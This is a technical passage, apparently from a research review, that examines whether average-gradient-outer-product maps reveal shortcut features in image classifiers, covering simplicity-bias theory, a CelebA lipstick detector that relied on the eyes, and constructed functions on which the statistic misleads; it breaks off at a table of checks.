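The 16 excluded datasets would have been useful as well. In some of them, the network may have trained on the spike without coming to rely on it, and a good detector should then report nothing. The study doesn't report scores for such cases.

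### Why networks prefer the shortcut

Networks tend to learn simple rules even when more complicated ones would work equally well, which is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that feature allows. In one of their artificial datasets, a single threshold separates the two classes along one of the 50 features, while the classes alternate in five bands along each of the others. Every feature predicts the label perfectly, but the networks used only the single-threshold feature. They still used only that feature when noise limited its accuracy to 95%. The star's colour is also a single-threshold feature, but the shape that distinguishes a plane from a truck is not.

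Besides simplicity, a feature's availability affects whether a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish how available a feature is, or how easily a model can extract it from the input, from how predictive it is, or how reliably it indicates the label. They generated data from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough multiplier, networks favoured it even when it was less predictive. In images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, an 18-layer network favoured the larger shape.

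Their theory covers very wide two-layer networks and assumes that examples within a class vary little. Under these conditions, linear networks show no preference for available features, but networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, prefer the more available of two equally predictive features. However, the proof replaces the ReLU network's exact kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the preference but gives little information about its size.

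LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the training process. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR rule), so neither predicts the label alone. The third value is the spurious feature, which usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

In a two-layer ReLU network, training proceeds roughly as follows:

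1. The third value correlates with the label, so its weights get a consistent push from the start. The constant part of the push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d.
2. Both sets of weights grow in proportion to their own size, so the early lead of the spurious feature becomes very large.
3. The network now classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. These examples contribute little to the loss gradient, which leaves little to drive the learning of the XOR rule.

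LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third value equals the label and to 0 on the others. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent. Early in training, every hidden unit's weight vector comes to point mostly along the third coordinate. The input gradient is a weighted sum of these vectors, and their contributions along that coordinate add up, so the AGOP of such a network would be largest at the shortcut.

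The proof assumes small starting weights, large batches of fresh data at every step, and a share of counterexamples that shrinks towards zero as d grows. The star data meet the last condition because they have no counterexamples, but they don't meet the fresh-data condition because the network saw the same 1,000 photographs repeatedly. In simulations where the share of counterexamples stays constant and is large enough, the network learns the XOR rule later in training, but some hidden units keep the shortcut. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found the same with other logical rules. Their networks learned the correct rule even when the spurious feature agreed with it 99% of the time, but kept the spurious feature and its output weights. A diagonal could therefore stay bright at a feature that now causes few errors.

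Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a different explanation. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns at different speeds, starting with those that have the largest eigenvalues. For a linear network and data that form Gaussian clusters, Lim and colleagues prove that directions towards clusters with more data have larger eigenvalues. If most of the training data carry the shortcut, the network learns it first.

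This is compatible with the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no preference, because one theory concerns an advantage in feature scale and the other an advantage in the amount of data. Lim and colleagues also point out that real clusters are not tight, and the effect they find in the trained network disappears when the variation within clusters is very small.

The researchers tested the idea beyond linear networks by measuring how well the label suggested by the shortcut aligns with the top of the kernel. On digits with a patch in the corner, alignment increased as the patch grew from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. In an 18-layer network trained on photographs, the shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. However, the researchers had chosen these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this part of the test is somewhat circular.

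Training choices can change the preference too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a linear task one after another, while an idealised version of the optimiser Muon doesn't learn this way. The paper cites evidence that Muon's faster learning may come with more reliance on spurious features. The star experiments used only stochastic gradient descent and the optimiser Adam.

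### When a strong shortcut has small gradients

These theories explain why a network relies on a shortcut, but they don't guarantee that the shortcut has large gradients. The features that networks learn most easily can have small gradients.

The formula that Lim and colleagues derive for a trained linear network shows the problem. When the cluster means are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction towards a cluster has the size

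w = πm / (S + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the length of its mean and S is the average variance within clusters. For a linear network these weights make up the gradient, so w² is the AGOP's value along that direction.

Suppose two clusters that carry the shortcut each hold 45% of the data, two clusters of counterexamples each hold 5%, all the means have length 1, and S = 0.1. The weights are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones, so the AGOP is about six times larger along the shortcut directions. If the means of the large clusters become three times as long, the eigenvalue for these directions rises from 0.55 to 4.15, and the network learns them faster. But their weight falls to 0.33, so the AGOP is no longer larger along them. Moving from zero to the mean of a large cluster now changes the output by 0.98 instead of 0.82, so the model relies on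 the shortcut slightly more while the AGOP shows it less. Lim and colleagues list this mismatch between eigenvalue and final weight as a limitation of their theory.

This is the units problem again. A feature that spans a longer distance in the input can change the output just as much with a gentler slope. Hermann and colleagues used multipliers as high as 64. If a network relied equally on both features at that setting, the squared slope along the more available one would be 4,096 times smaller. Rescaling each direction by how much the data vary along it would correct this.

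A similar calculation suggests that the star was unusually easy to detect. Turning a black star gold changes the red and green values of at most 56 pixels, or 112 coordinates, from 0 to 1. A background that covers half the image might instead shift 13,824 coordinates by 0.3 each. If a network responds equally to both changes and spreads each response evenly over the affected coordinates, the diagonal is about 1,400 times brighter at the star than in the background. An auditor who looks for the brightest pixels will tend to find small, high-contrast marks and may overlook a background that affects the network just as much.

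### How far planted tests carry

The planted tests show that gradients can reveal a shortcut under favourable conditions. The star agreed with the label in every training image, so learning about planes and trucks could not improve the network's accuracy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that with more data, networks switch from simple shortcuts to complex features once the improvement in prediction justifies the extra complexity. With a perfect shortcut, adding photographs brings no such improvement. A harder test would lower the agreement to 90% or 70% and compare the star's brightness with the effect of swapping its colour.

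The star also stayed in one place, which makes it easier for the network to learn and easier to see in the diagonal. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of the classes. A fixed star appears at full contrast in the difference between the average truck and the average plane. If its position were random, it could be in any of 8,010 places, and a given pixel would be part of it in at most 0.7% of images. The star would almost vanish from the class averages, and the diagonal would show little, as when Katakam let the shape move from image to image.

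The experimenters also knew where to look. Someone who has put a star in the upper left corner will readily take a bright area there as evidence of the shortcut. An auditor who doesn't know where the shortcut is has to decide which of many bright areas deserve attention. The time series score replaces this judgement with a fixed rule, but it still missed about a fifth of the planted shortcuts, even though these were also strong and fixed in place.

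A planted test should also include cases in which the detector should give no signal. The digit experiment already has one. The photograph predicts the label as well as the digit does, but the networks do not use it, and the diagonal is dark there. The star experiments lack such a case. One could add it by giving the stars random colours, retraining the network and checking that the corner goes dark.

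Hospital tags can be planted on radiographs to test whether someone can find a shortcut without knowing what it is. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also examined a lipstick detector with no planted shortcut, which turned out to rely on the eyes.

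## A lipstick classifier that relied on the eyes

CelebA contains more than 150,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled for up to 40 attributes such as smiling, earrings and lipstick. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 40,000 of these faces to detect lipstick. The network classified 90.79% of the test images correctly.

The AGOP diagonal of the lipstick detector was bright at the eyes, when it should have been bright at the mouth. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, accuracy fell by 3.66 percentage points, to 87.13%. When they replaced the eye region that the diagonal had marked, accuracy fell by 27.22 points, to 63.57%. If half of the test faces wear lipstick, as in the paper's balanced CelebA tasks, guessing would score 50%, so the eye replacement removed two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing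 and the lip replacement removed about a tenth.

The paper's appendix repeats the test on a recursive feature machine. The paper's first version, *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, reports different figures for a lipstick network and also covers an earring classifier, whose map was bright at the eyes too.

| Model | Points lost, eyes replaced | Points lost, expected region replaced |
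|---|---|---|
| Lipstick network | 27.22 | 3.66 (lips) |
| Lipstick RFM | 39.06 | 6.02 (lips) |
| Lipstick network, first version | 35 | 5 (lips) |
| Earring network, first version | 22.86 | 4.53 (ears) |

Replacing the eyes did far more damage in every case. This is good evidence that these models rely on the eyes, but the size of the effect is less certain because of how the researchers made the replacements.

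### How much the replacements prove

The researchers used the diagonal to choose the eye region, then replaced that region to test the diagonal. This isn't fully circular, since replacing those pixels could have made no difference. But the comparison with the lips is unfair, because the eye mask consists of the pixels to which the model is most sensitive, while the lip mask presumably covers the mouth whether or not each pixel matters. A fairer test would use the same rule to choose the same number of pixels from each region, and compare both with random masks of that size. Replacing the hair, cheeks and forehead as well would show whether the size of the diagonal entries in a region predicts the loss of accuracy there.

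In the first version, the researchers took the mask from an RFM and tested it on a neural network. The network still lost 35 points, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing the pixels with the model being tested.

The two masks may also differ in area, and a larger edit could lower accuracy more just because it changes more of the image. Mask sizes are reported for the earring test, where the ear mask has 17,280 "pixels" and the eye mask has 426. A 96 by 96 image has only 9,216 pixels, so these figures must count the three colour channels separately. The ear mask therefore covers 62.5% of the image and the eye mask 1.5%. Replacing the ear region lowered accuracy only a fifth as much as replacing the eye region, so area can't explain the result for earrings.

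The same figures are partial evidence against the objection that pasted eyes make a face look unlike anything in the training data, since an image with 62.5% of its pixels from someone else should look at least as odd as one with only the eyes replaced. Still, a mask of the most sensitive pixels could have a ragged outline that itself disturbs the network. To check this, one could paste eyes from one lipstick wearer onto another, and then from a wearer onto a non-wearer. Both edits leave similar seams, but only the second changes what the eyes indicate about lipstick.

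A more serious problem is that the researchers took the replacements from a single donor. Suppose a network adds a lip score, +2 for wearers and −2 for non-wearers, to an eye score, usually +1 for wearers and −1 for non-wearers, and predicts lipstick when the total is positive. Now suppose the donor has heavy eye make-up that scores +3 and ambiguous lips that score 0. With the donor's eyes, every non-wearer gets −2 + 3 = 1, so the network predicts lipstick on every face and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. With the donor's lips, the prediction depends only on the eyes and accuracy stays at 100%. The experiment would suggest that the network relies only on the eyes, although the lips typically count twice as much.

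Shuffling each region between test images, as Shah and colleagues did with their digits, would avoid this. In the example, shuffling the eyes would not change accuracy, and shuffling the lips would reduce it to 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for wearers and non-wearers would also help, because an extreme donor causes all the errors to fall in one group.

Retraining the network from other random starting weights would also be useful. According to the paper's methods section, the lipstick network had two hidden layers of 5 units each, although the figure caption describes five hidden layers. If the methods section is right, the first layer can respond to at most five directions in the image, and a different start might lead to different ones. The RFM result makes it unlikely that the reliance on the eyes is an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show how much the 27.22 points would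 vary between runs.

The paper and its appendix report no random masks, other regions of equal size, additional donors or repeated runs for the lipstick test. All of these checks would take little work, since most only require editing test images and running the trained network again.

The paper also doesn't show how often the diagonal misses a shortcut. It shows maps for a dozen CelebA attributes, but the researchers made replacements only where the map looked wrong. A necktie detector with a bright patch at the collar might still rely heavily on the jaw or the hair. Estimating how often this happens would require making the same replacements for attributes whose maps look right.

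### Whether the eyes are a spurious feature

Eye make-up and lipstick often go together, so it is not surprising that the eyes help to predict lipstick. The researchers trained an RFM on only the pixels with the largest diagonal entries, and it detected lipstick with 91.62% accuracy, compared with 90.53% for a neural network that used the whole face. If those pixels are mostly around the eyes, as the map suggests, a model can detect lipstick in this dataset with little information from the mouth.

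Whether this is a fault depends on how the classifier is used, and the AGOP is the same either way. Someone sorting more photographs of the same kind might reasonably accept a classifier that uses eye make-up. But if a cosmetics company wanted to count people who wear lipstick without other make-up, the classifier would fail on those people.

The diagonal also doesn't show which property of the eyes affects the score. It could be mascara, eye shadow, the shape of the eyebrows or something else that correlates with gender. *Attention IoU* (2025) describes a similar possibility for hair colour. Blond hair in CelebA correlates with the label "not male", so a classifier trained to detect blond hair may also use gendered parts of the face. A lipstick classifier and an earring classifier could both use the eyes for this reason. Adding eye make-up to a bare face without changing the rest of the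 photograph would separate the effect of make-up from that of gender.

The maps depend on the task, since the first version of the paper reports a correlation of only 0.110 between the diagonals for glasses and for moustaches. This counts against the explanation that the eyes are bright simply because they are a high-contrast part of every face.

### Why the map is readable

The CelebA photographs are aligned, so the eyes, nose and mouth are in nearly the same place in each one. A pixel in the eye region therefore shows an eye in almost every image, and the squared gradients there add up to a bright spot that a person can recognise. Alignment also helps the network, because a fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel and would otherwise have to learn to detect an eye separately in each position.

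The paper's second dataset, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers. The task is to read the digit in the centre, which may have other digits beside it. The diagonal is bright in the central columns of the image, which correctly shows that the network uses the central digit and mostly ignores its neighbours. Only the position of the central digit is fixed, though, so averaging over images with different digits doesn't show the strokes the network uses to tell a 3 from an 8.

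If the position varies too, the diagonal no longer shows even the location. In Katakam's experiment with moving shapes, the gradient of a single image had an overlap of 0.225 with the shape, compared with 0.08 for the diagonal. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, reached 0.540, and their brightest pixel fell inside the shape in 97% of images. The network was clearly responding to the shape in each image, but averaging over images removed the shape from the diagonal.

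Katakam's larger experiment suggests that this also happens in more realistic scenes. An 18-layer network learned to tell whether most of the objects in a rendered scene were metal or rubber, with 91.5% accuracy. The overlap between the AGOP diagonal and the objects was 0.149, compared with 0.130 for a random map and 0.109 for integrated gradients. The diagonal is the same for every image, and its brightest pixel never fell on an object in 500 test scenes, although objects cover about 16% of the average image. An auditor can't tell from the map whether the network was using the background or the averaging blurred the objects away.

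### Averaging over patches

Since a convolutional network shares its filters across positions, it makes sense to pool its gradients across positions too. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, divide each image into overlapping patches of the same size as the filters. They compute the gradient of the output with respect to each patch and add up the outer products over all positions as well as all images:

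M = Σₚ Σᵢⱼ gₚᵢⱼ gₚᵢⱼᵀ

Here gₚᵢⱼ is the gradient for the patch at position (i, j) in image p. For 3 by 3 colour patches, M is 27 by 27, whatever the size of the image. Its top eigenvectors are small patterns that the output is sensitive to, wherever they occur.

The matrix M can be written in terms of the layer's filters. If the rows of W are the filters, the layer multiplies each patch by W, and by the chain rule the gradient for that patch is Wᵀ times the gradient at the layer's output. M is therefore WᵀSW, where S is the sum of the outer products of those output gradients. If S is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, M is close to a multiple of WᵀW. Beaglehole and colleagues conjecture that M and WᵀW become proportional during training, which extends the neural feature ansatz to convolutional layers. They prove it for one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under conditions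 on the rest of the network. In AlexNet and VGG13, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between M and WᵀW was above 0.9 in every convolutional layer.

The patch-based AGOP can handle features whose position varies from image to image. In one experiment, the researchers placed handwritten digits at random positions in a larger image of noise. Convolutional networks and a convolutional version of the RFM, which reweights patches by the AGOP, amplified the digits and suppressed the noise. Both methods were far more accurate than a kernel method that cannot adapt its features.

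This is an easy case for finding a shortcut, however, because everything except the digit is noise. In a photograph of a cow on grass, both the cow and the grass have structure, and the method would have to show which one the prediction depends on. None of the paper's main experiments includes a spurious feature. A harder test would place two digits at random in each image, with only one related to the label.

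Like the filters, M contains no record of position. To draw a map for a particular image, Beaglehole and colleagues multiply each patch by the square root of M and plot the length of the result. Two identical patches therefore always get the same brightness, even if the output depends on only one of them. Suppose a network responds to green patches in the lower half of the image and ignores them in the upper half. M's only important direction is green, so the map is bright at both the grass at the bottom and a green hat at the top. The map shows where a pattern occurs, but an auditor still needs the separate gradients for each position to find out where the pattern affects the prediction.

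The first layer's patches are also too small to contain most objects. The top eigenvectors that the researchers obtained from house numbers look like edge detectors, and they also pick out edges in ImageNet photographs of different things. This is interesting as an account of how edge detectors arise, but it is discouraging for an audit, because a classifier that relies on grass and one that relies on cows both need edges, so their first-layer matrices could look much the same. Patches in deeper layers cover more of the original image, but their coordinates are internal activations, so an auditor has to work out what each eigenvector means before deciding whether it represents a shortcut.

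### Later searches for unplanted shortcuts

No later published study appears to have replicated the lipstick test or used the AGOP to look for shortcuts that researchers had not planted in image classifiers. Katakam's study comes closest, but it measures whether maps match a known signal. In its condition with a misleading background, the networks scored only about 50%, so there was no working classifier to examine.

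The lipstick result is also missing from the abstract of the 2024 *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, which doesn't mention spurious features either, and from UC San Diego's announcement, *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, which uses the glasses detector as its example. The full article may still include the experiment. In the announcement, Beaglehole says that with the formula "one can simply interpret which features the network is using". That is easier for glasses, where the map matches what people expect, than for lipstick, where the researchers had to edit the photographs to confirm the interpretation.

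Other methods have found shortcuts that nobody planted. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) uses components of a classifier's internal features to find candidates such as bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas. To check them, the researchers searched the web for unedited photographs that contain the suspected feature but not the object, and found some that the classifier still assigned to the object's class. The equivalent for lipstick would be a set of unedited photographs of people with eye make-up and bare lips. These people might differ from the rest of CelebA in other ways, so the test would not isolate the effect of the eyes as well as a careful edit, but it would show directly whether the classifier fails on faces where the shortcut should mislead it.

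## Constructed functions on which the statistic misleads

Nobody knew in advance what the lipstick network relied on, so the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues could not show whether the AGOP diagonal had missed anything. If the model is a short formula, one can calculate both its gradients and the effect of changing each input, and compare them. Two papers from 2025 contain three such formulas, which were built to test the neural feature ansatz but are at least as useful for testing the AGOP as a detector.

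### How well weights mirror gradients

The ansatz has broad experimental support, but the measures of agreement are not strict. Across the 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the trained NFMs on these tasks correlated better with the AGOP than with the NFMs from before training, so training had moved the weights in the expected direction. In a network that detects rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the next four.

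Two matrices can look similar even before training. Tansley and colleagues compared the NFM of a network with five linear layers with the fifth root of its AGOP, using cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and equals 1 if the lists are proportional. The similarity was 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000. A fifth root brings the eigenvalues closer together, so both matrices probably resembled the identity from the start.

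The chain rule explains part of the agreement. As in a convolutional layer, the NFM is WᵀW and the AGOP is WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the gradients at the layer's output. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, tested whether the shared factor W is enough to explain the agreement. In a network trained on a sum of products of inputs, the correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53. So training must also align K with W.

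They trace this to the first steps of gradient descent. Let the rows of X be the training inputs, let the rows of G be the gradients at the layer's output, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the derivative of the loss for each example. The first change in the weights is proportional to GᵀDX. If we compute the two matrices from this change alone, they are proportional to

NFM: XᵀD(GGᵀ)DX

AGOP: XᵀD(GGᵀ)²DX

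The two results differ only by one extra power of GGᵀ. GGᵀ and its square have the same eigenvectors, so if one eigenvalue dominates, the two results are nearly proportional. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between the results tends to 1 for very wide two-layer networks on inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

This argument covers only the change in the weights at the start of training. If the starting weights are large, they dominate the NFM, which then stays close to the identity. The researchers also constructed datasets on which the early correlation is low, so gradient descent doesn't guarantee alignment on all data.

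### Two exact results

The 1/L rule that Tansley and colleagues prove for linear networks takes only a few lines to derive. The network is f(x) = W_L⋯W₁x, and the proof assumes that neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning that Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ = WₗWₗᵀ. With three layers, one can replace the innermost product twice:

A = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀW₃)W₂W₁

= W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₂W₂ᵀ)W₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁

= W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)²W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)³

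The same steps work for any number of layers L, so the first layer's NFM is the AGOP to the power 1/L. The exponent 1/2 in the *Science* paper is the two-layer case.

Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps balanced layers balanced. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay, which penalises large weights, shrinks the imbalance exponentially. The relation also emerged in experiments with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, although more slowly in deeper networks.

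Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a different relation that also holds for nonlinear networks. Let h(xᵢ) be the input to a layer for example i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output Wh(xᵢ). Training minimises the average loss plus a weight decay term (λ/2)‖W‖². Once training has converged, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

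λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢh(xᵢ)ᵀ = 0

Now multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, written ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ

According to the theorem, the NFM reflects the gradients of the loss multiplied by the inputs, not the squared gradients of the output. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side of the theorem generally matched the NFM better than the AGOP did.

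The theorem requires weight decay and convergence. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between its right-hand side and the NFM was low for most of training and rose sharply only towards the end. The theorem is of little direct use in an audit, since anyone who has the weights can compute WᵀW without it. It is useful here because it holds whether or not the ansatz does, which helped Boix-Adsera and colleagues look for cases where the NFM and the AGOP disagree.

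### A feature that is dormant in training

Their example has four inputs and the target

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability 0.00001, each coordinate is instead 0, 1 or 2 at random. The researchers trained a network with ten hidden units that square their inputs, using the exact average loss over this mixture instead of a finite sample. The cosine similarity between the network's NFM and its AGOP was below 0.068, while the similarity between the NFM and the theorem's matrix reached 0.994.

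The gradient of the target is (0.02x₂, 0.02x₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0) at the common input. For the random inputs, the mean square of each coordinate is 5/3. This gives the following AGOP diagonals for the target, which the trained network approximates:

| Inputs in the average | x₁ and x₂, each | x₃ and x₄, each |
|---|---|---|
| Training mixture | 0.0004 | 0.000017 |
| Random inputs only | 0.00067 | 1.67 |

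Both rows are for the same function, but x₁ ranks above x₃ by a factor of 24 on the training mixture, while x₃ ranks above x₁ by a factor of 2,500 on the random inputs. An auditor with a sample of 2,000 training inputs would do even worse, because the sample has a 98% chance of containing no random inputs, in which case the entries for x₃ and x₄ are exactly zero.

This matters if the inputs change after deployment. Suppose a photo classifier has learned from a few examples that a watermark indicates one class, and someone then uses the classifier on a collection of mostly watermarked photographs. An AGOP computed on the training photographs would barely show the reliance on the watermark, because a low entry means only that the output is insensitive to the feature around the inputs used. The same problem arises in engineering, where *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) warns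 against discarding parameters that look unimportant on average, since the output can still be highly sensitive to them in some regions.

The example is extreme, because x₃ would rank first on the training mixture too if more than about one input in 4,200 were random. A training set of 50,000 images would probably contain no examples as rare as those in the experiment, so a network could not learn from them. But in a set of a million images, a feature that occurs once in 10,000 appears about 100 times. That may well be often enough for a network to learn it, yet still too rare to have much effect on the average.

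Here the weights are more informative than the gradients. Weight decay favours the smallest weights that compute the function, and a term with coefficient 1 needs larger weights than a term with coefficient 0.02. For the smallest weights that compute the target exactly, the NFM's diagonal entries for x₃ and x₄ are about 14 times those for x₁ and x₂. The cosine similarity between that NFM and the AGOP is 0.08 when the AGOP is averaged over the training mixture but 0.86 when it is averaged over the random inputs, so whether the ansatz appears to hold also depends on the choice of inputs.

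### A step between two clusters

A feature can also have a zero gradient at every input even though it varies widely in the data. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) gives an example in which half of the values of x lie between 0 and 1 and the other half between 2 and 3. The function is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, and rises smoothly in the gap. Its derivative is zero wherever there are data, so its AGOP is zero, even though x completely determines the output.

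A small network with two ReLU units can do nearly the same thing. It computes f(x) = [x − 1]₊ − [x − 2]₊, where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, so its gradient is 0 on both and the AGOP is 0. The NFM is 2 because both first-layer weights are 1.

Many spurious features come in two clusters like this, because a mark is either present or absent. The training data doesn't determine how the network's output should behave between the clusters. The AGOP shows the feature if the output rises steadily across the gap, as it did for the star, but not if the output rises abruptly in the middle.

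### A ripple too small to matter

The opposite error occurs with a function from Tansley and colleagues:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂

With n = 10, the function is 0.1 cos(100x₁) + x₂, and its derivative with respect to x₁ is −10 sin(100x₁). If x₁ is uniform between −π and π, the squared sine averages 1/2, so the diagonal entries of the AGOP are 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. An auditor using these entries would conclude that the model depends almost entirely on x₁. But changing x₁ moves the output by at most 0.2, while changing x₂ can move it by more than 6 if x₂ covers the same range.

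The size of the change determines which input matters more. A step of 0.01 in x₁ can move the output by 0.096, compared with 0.01 for the same step in x₂. With a step of 1, x₁ moves the output by at most 0.2, while x₂ moves it by 1. The AGOP correctly measures sensitivity to very small changes, which could matter to someone worried about tiny, deliberate alterations, but it mismeasures reliance on a feature that changes by realistic amounts.

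Tansley and colleagues use the function to show that models with similar predictions can have very different AGOPs. The predictions of the simpler model f(x) = x₂ are always within 0.1 of the function's values, but the cosine similarity between the two AGOPs is only 0.02. Conversely, adding a large constant to a model ruins its predictions but leaves its AGOP unchanged.

Engineers have a theorem that explains why this error is possible. They often measure a feature's importance by its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves the feature, alone or in combination with others. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, show that for independent inputs

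Vⱼ ≤ Cⱼ νⱼ

where νⱼ is the mean squared derivative for feature j, Vⱼ is the variance involving that feature (the total Sobol index before dividing by the output's variance), and Cⱼ depends only on the feature's distribution. For a uniform feature on an interval from a to b, the constant can be (b − a)²/π², which is 4 here. For x₂, the bound is 4 and the true value is 3.29. For x₁, the bound is 200 and the true value is 0.005.

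A small mean squared derivative therefore guarantees a small contribution to the variance, but a large one doesn't guarantee a large contribution. The guarantee doesn't carry over to image classifiers, because the theorem assumes independent inputs and neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so an auditor can't safely ignore the dark parts of a diagonal. The inequality also needs a finite constant, and Roustant and colleagues gave the two-cluster example because no finite constant exists for it.

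Lamboni and colleagues compared mean squared derivatives with total Sobol indices on a standard test function with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten have much influence. The mean squared derivatives separated the two groups well, with values above 1,300 for every influential input and below 43 for the first four of the others. They ranked the inputs within the influential group less reliably. The seventh and ninth inputs were both uniform between 0 and 1. The seventh had a mean squared derivative about three times as large as the ninth's, but its total Sobol index was 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the ninth.

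This agrees with *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014), a survey with almost the same title, which concludes that the two rankings are similar for linear and nearly linear models but can differ greatly for highly nonlinear ones. Noise causes a similar problem because it adds steep slopes while changing the output little. In tests on noisy functions in *Global Activity Scores* (2025), derivative-based measures identified the influential inputs less reliably than the paper's alternative. The cosine example doesn't show how much small-scale ripple a trained image classifier has, which would have to be measured.

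### Weights that do not mirror the gradients

The third function, also from Tansley and colleagues, is

f(x₁, x₂) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊

A network with two ReLU units computes it exactly, with one unit for each input. W is then the identity matrix, and so is the NFM. If the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants, each derivative is 1 half of the time, and both are 1 a quarter of the time. This gives

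A = [[1/2, 1/4], [1/4, 1/2]]

The eigenvalues of A are 3/4 and 1/4, so the eigenvalues of A^α have ratio 3^α for any α > 0. This ratio is never 1, but the eigenvalues of the identity are equal, so the ansatz fails for every such exponent. The diagonals of both matrices still rank the two features equally, which is correct because the function depends on them equally.

The example also shows that a high correlation proves little. The Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is exactly 1, because it ignores a constant added to every entry, and A is 1/4 of the identity plus 1/4 in every position. The cosine similarity, which doesn't ignore the constant, is 0.89. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the Pearson correlation for their 121 tasks, so their results are good evidence that the two matrices resemble each other, but weaker evidence that one is proportional to a power of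 the other.

Adding a third hidden unit that computes [x₁ + x₂]₊ and has no connection to the output changes the NFM to [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. This is proportional to A, so the ansatz now holds with exponent 1, although the network still computes the same function. A different unconnected unit, with weights (0, 10), would instead make the NFM misleading by raising its entry for x₂ from 1 to 101. Weight decay would eventually remove such units, but not every training procedure uses it.

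Discussions of the ansatz tend to conflate the claim that a network's weights mirror its gradients with the claim that its gradients reveal what it relies on. Only the second claim is true for [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, but the cosine function can reverse this. Suppose one hidden unit computes cos(100x₁), another passes x₂ on unchanged, and the output weights are 0.1 and 1. The NFM then has 10,000 and 1 on its diagonal and the AGOP has 50 and 1, so the NFM equals the AGOP raised to the power of about 2.35. The ansatz holds, but both matrices wrongly rank x₁ above x₂.

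Evidence for or against the ansatz is therefore not evidence about whether the AGOP detects shortcuts. A counterexample to the ansatz counts only against reading the weights in place of the AGOP.

The AGOP and the weights can also differ in trained networks. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained networks with an idealised version of the optimiser Muon on targets that depend on only a few directions. The top eigenvectors of the AGOP aligned with those directions, but the measurements showed that the weights need not concentrate there too. An exponent below 1 in the ansatz could produce such a gap. For example, if 5 of 100 dimensions matter, and 90% of the AGOP is spread evenly over those 5 and the rest evenly over the other 95, taking the square root of the matrix reduces the share of the 5 to 41%. Kumar also notes that the result does not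 by itself contradict a relation between a network's weights and its own AGOP.

A weaker version of the ansatz would require only that the NFM and the AGOP share their eigenvectors. The function [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊ satisfies it trivially, since every vector is an eigenvector of the identity. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, studies this version and concludes that even it does not always hold after training. How well the matrices align depends on the layer and on the scale of its weights. In deeper networks, large sources of misalignment sometimes cancelled each other out, leaving the matrices well aligned. An auditor who wants to substitute the NFM for the AGOP should therefore compare the two on the network in question.

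### Checks that expose these errors

An auditor can compute the AGOP on other inputs, make larger changes to the inputs, or compare the AGOP with the NFM. None of these checks catches every error:

| Error | Other inputs | Larger changes | Comparison with the NFM |
|---|---|---|---|
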